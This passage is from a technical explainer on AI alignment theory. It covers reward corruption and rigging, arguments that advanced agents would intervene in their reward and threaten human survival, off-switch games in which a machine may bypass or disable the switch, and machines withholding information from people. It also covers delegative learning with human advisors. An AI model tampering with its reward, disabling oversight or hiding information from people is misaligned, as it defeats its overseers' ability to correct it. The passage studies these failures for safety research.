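Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. If the corrupting action added 10 only to scores about itself, its average in the example would be 5, compared with 1 for the useful action. But if the machine took the corrupting action only 5% of the time, that action's average would be 0.5, and the machine would learn in the right direction. They suspect that a weaker guarantee of this kind holds when such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

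The human's task is also harder. The algorithms look only one step ahead, so the human's scores must account for long-term consequences, and the human has to judge actions that nobody took. In the experiments, a trained network gave the scores instead of a person. In a simulated 3D task, a standard reinforcement learner ended with corrupted feedback in 78% of episodes. A learner that used approval without decoupling did so in 18%, and the matching decoupled learner in 6%, the same rate as a system trained on feedback it could not alter. Penalising any corruption that a detector noticed did not help; that learner's rate was 84%. This is fairly good evidence for removing the incentive to corrupt feedback instead of trying to detect corruption, though it comes from two training runs per method.

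### Choosing whom to ask

Corruption is easy to define when there is a true signal that the observed one can differ from. But a machine can also steer what it learns when every answer it receives is genuine. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study machines that learn a reward function while pursuing it. They start from the term P(U | h) in Dewey's formula.

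In their example, a child can ask only one parent which career to pursue, and will adopt the one that parent recommends. The banker's reward function assigns 10 to success as a banker, and the doctor's assigns 1 to success as a doctor. How the child can use this difference depends on what each parent would answer.

| What the child believes | Type of learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
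|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to recommend either career | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | It can change the answer but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | It decides the answer |

A process is uninfluenceable if the machine's probabilities are always beliefs about a fixed fact. Formally, there must be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment, such that after any complete history h

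P(R | h) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | h)

The middle row fails this test. In the environment where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, asking either parent makes the child certain of that parent's answer, so no single rule for that environment fits both outcomes. The process is still unriggable, which means that no policy changes the average of the reward functions the machine might learn, weighted by their probabilities. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, analyse a closely related incentive to tamper with feedback.

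In the bottom row the child asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child would then end with 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under either reward function alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this fault is general. A process is riggable exactly when we can relabel its reward functions so that the machine's preferred policy is certain to do worse than some other policy under every one of them.

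Such a machine may also avoid learning. In a small grid world, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the machine has this information, but it never asks. Until it asks, it gives the banker's reward function half weight, so it calculates a score of 4.9 for fetching the money and 0.9 for training as a doctor.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker form of the converse also holds. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every complete history and so leads to the same best behaviour. The substitute can be odd. In the substitute for the middle row, the true objective when both parents favour banking is one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

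Unriggable processes can also go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the machine can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded for a black win when it plays white and for a white win when it plays black. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the machine now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

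An assistance game avoids these faults by construction, because the machine uses the same model to predict the human and to learn about a fixed θ. The child in the bottom row learns in a way that is inconsistent with its own predictions, because it treats an answer it could already predict as new information.

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Bostrom's sealed envelope is already uninfluenceable, since nothing the machine does can change what someone wrote yesterday. An envelope that someone will fill in an hour from now is riggable. The remedy is to have the machine learn what the person would have written if nobody had switched it on. The machine can still interfere with the real envelope, but it learns nothing about the imagined one by doing so.

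According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To prevent rigging, the designers have to decide in advance what counts as asking people and which people to ask, when they know least about what might go wrong.

### Evidence about the world or about the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that for a capable enough machine, the problem lies in the reward data themselves. Suppose people send a high reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The machine could hypothesize that its goal is a satisfactory world, or that its goal is to receive the reward. Both hypotheses predict every reward so far, so the data can't distinguish between them. Further data can't refute the second hypothesis, because the machine only ever receives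 the reward signal.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that, given a few assumptions, the machine will have an incentive to intervene in how it gets its reward. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* goes further and argues that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival. Each step leading to that conclusion can be disputed.

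**The machine forms both hypotheses.** This is plausible for any system that can model how its rewards reach it. A simple learner that never represents the signal as a separate thing would not form both.

**The machine's prior does not strongly favour the intended hypothesis.** Designers might build in such a preference, but it must be stronger the more time the machine has left. Suppose that serving people yields an average reward of 0.8 per step under either hypothesis, while controlling the signal yields 1 if the signal is the goal and 0 if the world is. Trying to control the signal for one step reveals which hypothesis is true. If the machine gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and has 1,000 steps left, trying has an expected gain of about 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 and an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It stops being worthwhile only when the probability is below about 0.4%,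 or about 0.0004% with a million steps left.

**It plans ahead and accounts for the value of finding out.** With only one step left, the same attempt would lose 0.7 on average. This is the argument for myopic machines, and it is consistent with the lower rates of corruption in the experiments by Uesato and colleagues. But the approval learners in those experiments still corrupted the feedback when an opportunity lay directly in their path.

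**The agent pursues what it infers from reward.** Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* includes the question of whether a trained system aims at reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, so the system may end up with a set of habits, or some other goal, instead of a plan to obtain more reward. This seems the most serious objection for systems trained in the usual way. It limits which systems the argument covers, though a system with some other unintended goal would still be a concern.

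**It can succeed.** A machine with few available actions may have no way to intervene. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* lists among the paper's assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win. Good security aims to make the game impossible to win, in which case this assumption would not apply.

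If all five hold, the conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to avoid the conclusion, and have concerns about each. They also consider quantilisation, the general name for choosing randomly among options that look good, as Everitt and colleagues proposed.

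### The off-switch game

A human who can switch the machine off might limit this damage, as long as the machine doesn't interfere with the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a machine would choose to leave the switch alone. The machine has a plan worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

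A perfect judge allows the plan exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. If U is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, acting is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 0.25, because half the time the plan goes ahead with an average value of 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as in the Value of Learning Theorem, since the human's decision gives the machine information about U and the machine gives up no utility to get it.

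Now suppose U lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Acting is worth 0.5. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.5625, an improvement of only 0.0625. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth

(1 − e) × 0.5625 + e × (−0.0625) = 0.5625 − 0.625e

This falls below 0.5 once e exceeds 10%.

| Range of U | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
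|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 10% |
| −0.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9025 | 0.3% |

Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make a machine defer. All three rows have the same spread, yet the machine in the bottom row will bypass almost any real human. A machine also acts on its own estimate of the human's error rate. If a human errs 5% of the time and the machine in the middle row estimates 15%, it goes ahead when it should have waited, even though the plan has a one in four chance of being harmful.

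People probably err less when more is at stake, which helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such a human with a version of Boltzmann-rational choice. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction)

S is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the plan as U rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. If the human's decision did not depend on U, like a switch that lightning might trip, S would be zero and the machine would never gain by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) does not assume a normal distribution or this model of error, and shows that the machine's choice then depends on only five statistics.

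When S is low, the machine sometimes has good reason to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the car to obey the passenger. But this is a problem when the machine itself decides which people are, like the toddler, unfit to control it.

If designers keep a machine less certain than its evidence warrants, it will be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. A machine that learns from other channels will become more certain over time anyway, and deferring becomes less valuable as it does. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the human's decision is not the only source of information, the machine may do best to disable the switch, learn what it can elsewhere and then decide.

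Even perfect human judgment may not be enough if the machine has information the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who do not see everything. Suppose a plan to delete some files is worth 1 if a backup exists and −2 if it doesn't, and only the machine can see whether one exists. A human who thinks the two cases are equally likely values the plan at −0.5 and presses the switch. When there is a backup, the machine serves this human better by going ahead without asking, although the human has made no mistake.

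### Preferences that change

In the off-switch game, U stays the same whatever the machine does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the machine's actions change the reward function. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, θ stands for everything about a person that affects their judgement, including beliefs and moods. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ.

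In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it showed him some, he would come to want more. Each version of Bob disapproves of what the other wants, so no policy is best by both standards. They call such cases normatively ambiguous.

One response is to judge each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment, which is roughly what systems trained on clicks do. The first exposure then scores −100 and each later one scores +100, for a total of 800 over ten steps, so the machine converts him. Another response is to learn his preferences once, at the start, and keep using them. Because θ at the start is a fixed fact, a machine can learn about it by an uninfluenceable process. But protecting the evidence in this way does not necessarily protect Bob. If he is already a believer when the machine learns his preferences,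 it keeps showing him conspiracies for good, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

More data about Bob would not settle which version of him should count. The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and grows to love playing, and many people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for changing preferences. Each definition either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so restrictive that the machine could do nothing in many settings. They remain hopeful that machines can find acceptable compromises, since people help one another without a theory of changing preferences.

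### What the human gets to see

A machine can also change what a person's choices reveal by changing what the person sees, without changing the person's preferences. Lang and colleagues showed how training can reward this when evaluators have only partial information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons and colleagues study the same behavior when the machine's only goal is the human's. The human and the machine receive separate observations, whose probabilities depend on both of their actions, so the machine can affect what the human observes.

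Such a machine can sometimes help a person more by hiding useful information from them, because their choice then shows what they prefer. Suppose someone is choosing between two teas. The one they prefer is worth 1 to them and the other 0, and one of the two, equally likely to be either, has a discount worth 2. If they see the prices, they take the discounted tea whatever their taste, and get 2.5 on average. If the machine hides the prices, they take the tea they prefer and get 2 on average. They lose 0.5 today, but the machine learns which tea they like. If it will order for them on ten later days with no discounts, that knowledge is worth 0.5 a day, or 5 in all.

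So a machine whose only goal is to give a person what they want may still have a reason to keep information from them. That reason disappears if the person can tell the machine which tea they prefer, or if they think far enough ahead to show their preference by passing up the discount.

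## Handing decisions back to a human advisor

People can correct a machine after a mistake only if the damage can still be repaired. A trap is an action or state after which nobody can ever recover a substantial part of the attainable value. Kosoy illustrates traps with a panel of two identical-looking buttons. One brings lasting good and the other lasting harm, and the only way to find out which is which is to press one. If nobody presses either button within a minute, the harm happens anyway.

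### Why no learner does well in both worlds

In world X the good button is A, and in world Y it is B. Before the first press, the machine's observations are the same in both worlds, so it presses A with the same probability p in each. If the good button is worth 1 and the harmful one 0, the machine's average payoff is p in world X and 1 − p in world Y. These add up to 1, as in the pair of worlds Everitt and colleagues used for corrupted rewards, so the machine's regret is at least ½ in one of them.

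*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the same problem over a long period. In one environment, action a earns 1 at every step, but taking action b even once leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the other environment, the two actions swap roles. Every algorithm loses, on average, at least half of the attainable reward in one of the two, so its regret per step never shrinks. If the bad action earned 0 for only one step, the machine could try each action once and lose 1 in total.

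Researchers usually prove regret bounds by ruling out traps. They assume the environment has none, or they divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or disregard the damage that earlier episodes did. Algorithms that learn a wide range of environments under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a video game, but not in controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery, unless the algorithm can learn in a simulator that reproduces everything that matters.

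A cautious Bayesian machine can have the opposite fault. If it thinks lifting its left arm might plausibly send it to hell, it will never lift the arm, and so never learn that lifting it is harmless. Kosoy calls this Bayesian paranoia.

Whether a button counts as a trap also depends on what someone could have known. Suppose a fair coin inside the panel decides the outcome after the press. There is now only one world, and each button is worth ½ on average. A bad outcome is just as harmful as before, but the machine has no regret whichever button it presses, because nobody could do better.

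### What an advisor changes

Now suppose a human knows which button is good. The machine can hand over the decision, and the human presses the good button in either world. The impossibility argument no longer applies, because the same machine policy can lead to a different button being pressed in each world. If the same panel appears again, the machine can press the button it saw the human press.

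If a human presses the right button only 99% of the time, the machine can average at most 0.99 on the first panel. More observation would not help, because the first press is final. The theorems below therefore need strong assumptions about how people behave near traps, even when they allow people to make many mistakes elsewhere.

The theorems assume that the advisor already has the necessary knowledge, so they don't explain how people acquired it. Children rely on their parents to keep them out of danger, but humanity as a whole had nobody to ask. Kosoy speculates that we survived partly because it is hard for a small group to do irreversible damage to everyone, so each generation could learn from the last one's errors. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, replied that people also avoid traps by thinking. For example, they restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and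 they have avoided nuclear war without first testing what one would do.

### Learning both the objective and the dangers

Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a special case of an assistance game in which an advisor knows the environment and the reward function, while the machine knows neither and never sees a reward. At each step, the machine either takes an ordinary action or delegates the choice to the advisor through a special action, ⊥. If it delegates, the advisor's action has the same effect on the world as if the machine had taken it, and the machine sees what the advisor chose.

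The machine starts with a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses about the environment and the reward function, and one of these hypotheses must be true. The environment's response may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the environment doesn't have to be a Markov decision process. A reward n steps away counts e^(−n/t) times as much as a reward now, so a larger t makes the machine plan further ahead. With t = 1,000,000, a reward a million steps away counts 37% as much as a reward now.

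A set of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies, one for each t, has regret that shrinks to zero as t grows, whichever hypothesis is true. Kosoy scales the total value to between 0 and 1, so regret is the share of the attainable value that the machine loses.

The theorem requires an advisor whose chance of making a mistake falls quickly as the mistake becomes more costly:

P(a) ≤ exp(−β × loss(a)) × P(most likely action)

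Here loss(a) is the total value lost by taking action a once and then acting optimally. The most likely action must have zero loss, or the inequality would contradict itself. β still measures rationality, but it now multiplies long-term value and may grow with t.

Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions. One earns 1 now, one earns 0 now, and one earns 0 forever. With t = 1,000,000 and β = 10,000, an advisor who only just meets the condition behaves as follows:

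| Action | Share of total value lost | Probability that the advisor takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0 | 50.25% |
| Wasteful | 0.000001 | 49.75% |
| Trap | About 1 | About e^(−10,000) |

This advisor takes the useful action only slightly more often than the wasteful one, but almost certainly never enters the trap. A machine that always delegated to the advisor would get only about half of the attainable value. A machine that watches until it is clear which action the advisor takes most often, and then always takes that action, can get nearly all of it. The machine doesn't need to know beforehand which action has which effect, because the same policy works for all six ways of assigning the three effects to the three actions.

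### Why the exponent is two thirds

The theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3). A reader of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explained why by comparing the loss from bad choices the machine may make when it acts alone with the loss from bad choices the advisor may make when the machine delegates.

Suppose the machine delegates whenever every available action has an expected loss above a threshold of

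(1/β) × t^(−1/x)

where x is a number we can choose. It acts alone on at most about t steps that matter, so its loss from acting alone is at most about

t × (1/β) × t^(−1/x) = (1/β) × t^(1 − 1/x)

The advisor's average loss per delegation is at most about 1/β. An action with loss L contributes at most L × exp(−βL) to that average, which can't exceed 1/(eβ) however large L is.

The machine delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about losses as large as the threshold. The advisor's choice probabilities under these hypotheses then differ by roughly β times the threshold, or t^(−1/x). The information in one choice is proportional to the square of that difference. For the same reason, detecting a coin that lands heads 51% of the time takes about 100 times as many tosses as detecting one that lands heads 60% of the time. Each delegation therefore provides information of order t^(−2/x). Because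 the machine's initial uncertainty is finite, it delegates at most about t^(2/x) times.

The total loss is smallest when the two sources grow at the same rate:

1 − 1/x = 2/x, so x = 3

The table shows the effect of other choices for t = 1,000,000. Losses are in units of 1/β, and all figures ignore constants.

| x | Number of delegations, and the loss from them | Loss from acting alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
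| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 6 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |

With x = 3, the machine delegates about 10,000 times in a million steps, and its regret is about t^(2/3)/β, which shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). If β were 10,000, the estimated loss would be 20,000/10,000 = 2. This exceeds the total attainable value, so the estimate would guarantee nothing. The loss would fall to 0.02 if β were 1,000,000.

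The proof starts with a list of N hypotheses. The machine repeatedly updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis that becomes too improbable. It may occasionally discard the true one, which adds at most about N/t^(1/3) to its regret.

### How careful the advisor has to be

Everyday choices easily meet the minimum required for β. Suppose only the latest action affects the reward, and someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time because tea is worth one unit more. One unit at a single step is about 1/t of the total value, so this person's β is about t, well above the minimum.

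But the same β must apply to traps. With β = 10,000, an action that permanently destroys 1% of the total value must be e^100 times less likely than the advisor's most likely action. No person is that reliable, and *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* itself describes the assumption as unrealistically strong.

The guarantee can hold even though a noisy advisor always has some chance of entering a trap, because the machine's policy and the advisor's both depend on the planning horizon t, and the chance of entering a trap shrinks as t grows. If that chance were a fixed number p, the expected loss over t steps would be at least of order p × t, and the regret per step would never disappear. It makes sense for people to take more care when more of the future is at stake, but their care may not increase as fast as the theorem requires.

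### Avoidable corruption

The protocol also allows for corruption, which here means any event after which the advisor's choices no longer carry information about the original objective, such as a cut wire or manipulation by the machine. Everitt and colleagues dealt with corrupt states by collecting reports from elsewhere. Kosoy's machine instead learns from the advisor which actions to avoid.

The proof requires corruption to be avoidable, meaning that some policy can prevent it for a long time and still obtain nearly all the value. The advisor must also avoid it very strongly, acting as if the machine would start to minimise the human's utility as soon as corruption occurred. The proof builds this into an altered objective, which gives every history the worst possible rewards after corruption. What the advisor does after that point then doesn't matter, so by the earlier argument the machine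 can learn the altered objective. Because corruption is avoidable, a policy that does nearly as well as possible under the altered objective also does so under the real one.

As a reader pointed out, this definition can count being hit in the face with a brick on the second step as avoidable even if it is certain to happen, because the loss is small compared with the rest of time. The condition therefore restricts only corruption that causes lasting loss.

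Kosoy later replaced it with a more general treatment that also covers partial corruption. In the simplest case, a corrupted advisor can behave arbitrarily, but reaching a corrupt state requires an action that an uncorrupted advisor would never take.

### Bayesian machines and uncertain advisors

The theorem shows that a suitable family of policies exists. Kosoy also proves that a Bayesian machine does as well in the limit if it gives every hypothesis a positive prior probability and maximises expected value.

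The Bayesian machine's average regret under its prior is no higher than any other policy's. If some policy has an average regret of 0.001, the Bayesian machine's is at most 0.001. Its regret under a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.01 is then at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, because otherwise that hypothesis alone would push the average above 0.001. As t grows, the average shrinks to zero, and so does the regret under each hypothesis.

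It is unrealistic to assume that the advisor knows the whole environment, so a corollary covers an advisor who has only beliefs about it. If these beliefs are calibrated under the machine's prior, meaning that things the advisor believes with 90% probability are true 90% of the time, the machine does nearly as well as anyone could with those beliefs. On a panel where the human is 90% sure that A is the good button, the machine can get about 0.9 on average. Designers can therefore pass on what they know without writing it all into a prior. A second corollary guarantees nearly optimal results in the true environment if the advisor is uncertain only among environments that a machine can learn safely.

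### A merely sane advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* replaces the requirement that the human advisor favour the best action with a much weaker one. The advisor only has to avoid actions that destroy long-term value and to take a nearly optimal action with some small probability.

In exchange, the machine must observe the reward, and the environment must be a finite Markov decision process. The machine now learns the objective from the reward signal and uses the advisor mainly to learn which actions are safe. Both the advisor and the reward signal may be unreliable in a corrupt state, so the advisor must also avoid actions that lead there.

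Kosoy's 2019 paper gives an explicit bound by defining an advisor as ε-sane if they never enter a trap and, in every state, take some long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε. Someone who picks the useful action 5% of the time and the wasteful one 95% of the time is ε-sane for ε = 0.04. In the earlier protocol, a machine would conclude that this person preferred the wasteful action, but here it can observe that the useful action yields more reward.

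The machine has a list of N hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It then follows four steps:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be optimal under that hypothesis for T steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the machine acts. If not, it delegates.
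3. It updates its beliefs after every observation, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below η.
4. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the T steps are over, and delegates when there are none.

As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, any action that passes the check is one the advisor might really take, so it can't be a trap.

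Suppose the kitchen robot plans to heat water in a glass jug. Under one hypothesis, the jug is heatproof and the human heats water in it 20% of the time. Under the other, heating the jug would shatter it and injure someone, so the human never does. The robot delegates to the human. If the human heats the jug even once, the robot rules out the second hypothesis. If the human hasn't heated it after 21 delegations, the robot discards the first hypothesis, assuming equal starting probabilities and η = 0.01. If the jug is in fact heatproof, the robot has about a 1% chance of making this mistake, but the human would still get hot water from the kettle.

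### The explicit bound

Let t = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the machine. Averaged over the hypotheses, the regret is at most

C × [ηN + τ/T + √(T log N / (tη)) + (1/ε + |A|) × T log N / (tη²)]

C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions, and τ measures how much loss a recoverable error can cause. The first term comes from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, the second from changing plans every T steps, the third from following hypotheses that turn out to be false, and the last from interruptions by the advisor.

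A smaller η makes the machine safer but slower to learn. With the best choices of η and T, the regret under any one hypothesis is at most

C × [N⁶ × log N × (1/ε + |A|) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4) / t^(1/4)

The total loss over the horizon therefore grows in proportion to t^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to t^(1/4). For a million steps, t^(1/4) is about 32, compared with 10,000 in the earlier protocol. One reason for the difference is that a sane advisor never takes an unsafe action, so seeing the advisor take an action once shows that it is safe. The earlier machine has to detect small differences in how often the advisor takes each action.

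The bound depends only weakly on how often the advisor acts well. With three actions, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.0001 makes the bound about five times as large. It depends much more on the number of hypotheses. With N = 10, ε = 0.1, three actions, τ = 1 and C = 1, the bound doesn't fall below 0.1 until t reaches about 600 billion steps. The algorithm may do far better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

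### Pessimism about the unfamiliar

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, aim for a machine that does at least as well as a human mentor, rather than one that matches the best possible policy. They assume almost nothing about the mentor. The machine sees its rewards, which are always positive, and has a countable list of models of the world and another of models of the mentor. Each list must contain the true model.

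The machine ranks the world models by probability and considers the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst result under these models is best. Suppose a robot has three models of an untested shortcut:

| Model | Probability | Value of the usual route | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is solid | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
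| The floor is slippery | 37% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The floor will collapse | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

The robot considers only the first two models at the 95% level and takes the shortcut, because the shortcut's worst value under them is 0.8. At the 99% level, it considers all three models and keeps to the usual route.

Because a pessimistic machine won't explore, it sometimes asks the mentor to act. It samples a world model and a mentor model according to their probabilities and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's value exceeds the machine's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the machine defers to the mentor. For example, if the mentor would get 0.9, the machine's worst case is 0.6, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the machine defers with probability 0.3/2 = 15%. It always defers if every policy has a worst-case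 value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the machine eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking shrinks to zero. The total number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, a machine that asked with probability 1/n at step n would make about 14 requests on average in the first million steps, and the total would keep growing.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E that is simple enough for the machine's models to detect. Over the machine's whole lifetime, the probability that it causes E for the first time is at most

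(1 − level of pessimism) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c depends on E. The proof uses a hypothetical world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation made before E can distinguish the two worlds, so their relative probabilities stay the same until then. A sufficiently pessimistic machine therefore keeps the hypothetical world among the models it considers, gives any action that causes E a worst-case value of 0, and either does something else or defers.

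Nobody has to describe E to the machine, or even think of it. If the mentor would never cause some disaster, the machine probably won't either. Cohen and Hutter prefer this to having a human veto bad actions, because a person who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident might still fail to recognise the steps that lead to it.

The machine can do better than its mentor. If a mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and ½, the machine learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But it avoids causing unprecedented good as much as unprecedented harm. Also, nobody could compute its policy except with very simple sets of models.

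### Asking for help in an infinite world

A later line of work studies learners that ask for help in settings closer to ordinary learning theory, beginning with *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for Markov decision processes with irreversible changes and infinitely many states.

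A machine can't ask about every state if there are infinitely many, so this one applies what it learns in one state to similar ones. For example, a robot that has learned not to put a full glass near the edge of one table could apply this to a slightly higher table. Under standard assumptions from online learning, both its regret and its number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps. On average, the machine therefore loses less per step and asks for help less often over time, and no one has to reset the environment.

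| Work | What the machine assumes about the world | Guarantee | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | One of a countable list of environments and reward functions is true | Regret shrinks to zero as the horizon grows | At most of order t^(2/3) |
| Kosoy | One of N finite environments is true, and the reward is visible | Total loss of order t^(3/4) | Of order t^(1/4) |
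| Cohen and Hutter | One of a countable list of environments is true, and the reward is visible | Eventually as good as the mentor, and probably no unprecedented disaster | Probability of asking shrinks to zero |
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states, with knowledge that transfers between similar ones | Total regret grows more slowly than t | Grow more slowly than t |

Plaut and colleagues say theirs may be the first formal proof that a machine can earn high rewards and learn to manage without help in an unknown environment of unlimited size, where mistakes can do great harm and the machine can't start again. Kosoy had already proved a regret bound with traps and no resets, but only for a finite number of states. The newer proof assumes that similar states call for similar behaviour, which could fail near a trap if a small difference decides whether an action is safe.

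### Plans that the advisor doesn't understand

Taylor questioned whether the advisor would stay sane once the machine had begun a plan of its own. If a machine half builds a nuclear reactor and then hands over control, a person who knows nothing about reactors may not be able to avoid a disaster. That person might be sensible on their own, but the theorem requires good judgement in every state the machine can bring about.

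Kosoy accepted that this is a real problem. A machine that acted exactly as the advisor would have could still leave the advisor unable to continue its plan, because it would not have explained its reasoning. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. Since the advisor would never build a reactor without first writing down how it works, the machine wouldn't either.

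Taylor answered that this amounts to requiring the machine to be transparent. Kosoy partly agreed, but pointed out that here transparency follows from the delegation protocol and needs no separate technique. The proposal still lacks a formal analysis. Like Learning By Teaching without a debate, it also doesn't stop the machine from giving only one side of the argument.

Rohin Shah asked what the protocol adds to having a person review every action. Kosoy replied that the current version more or less achieves the same thing with fewer reviews, if we imagine a very conservative reviewer who rejects anything they don't understand.

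### An advisor who is always ready

The advisor must also be able to take over at any step, which is possible if the machine makes a few decisions a day but not if it makes hundreds per second. We could let the advisor take over for longer periods and treat each period as a single action, but the number of possible actions would grow exponentially with the length of the period. With four actions per step, a period of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. An advisor who takes the best action at each step half the time would take the best sequence only once in 1,024 periods. Kosoy considers this penalty too high and leaves better scheduling as an open problem.

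The theorems also assume that asking has no side effects. A real advisor remembers what they did and may behave differently next time.

### Useful actions that the advisor would never take

A machine that takes only actions its advisor might take may never reach some very good states. For example, someone who could never find a winning move against Kasparov can't show the machine that the move is safe. The problem is more serious if we want the machine to prevent disasters that people can't, because *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe.

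The machine can still do much better than its advisor. An advisor who takes the best action with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps completes the best sequence with probability 10^(−200). A machine that has learned which actions are safe and which are best can complete it every time. It doesn't need to have seen the human act in exactly the same state, because its hypotheses let it generalise from other states.

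Kosoy suggests that if the advisor never takes the best action, the machine can be compared with the best policy that uses only actions the advisor sometimes takes. Another extension allows the advisor a small chance of losing long-term value, so that the machine can help with dangers the advisor can't fully avoid. Both changes make the assumptions more realistic, but the first also weakens the guarantee.

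### Safety only in the limit

Michael Cohen has objected that value learning is safe only asymptotically. A guarantee about the distant future may allow any amount of harm before then. A machine could ruin the world on its first day and still behave optimally in the ruined world afterwards.

Kosoy answers that the limit in delegative reinforcement learning is taken as the planning horizon grows, not as time passes. For any given horizon, regret includes every loss from the first step. If the bound is 0.01, the machine can have at most a 1% chance of destroying all the attainable value at any time, including the first day. The machine is cautious from the start because it delegates any action that it isn't confident the advisor might take, and the confidence required rises as the horizon grows.

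This answers the objection in principle, but the bound is currently useful only over extremely long horizons. The safety theorem for the pessimistic machine also applies from the first step, but has a similar practical difficulty. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, keeping the chance of causing a particular unprecedented event below 1% requires a pessimism level of 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which should make the true model more probable and allow the machine to be less pessimistic.
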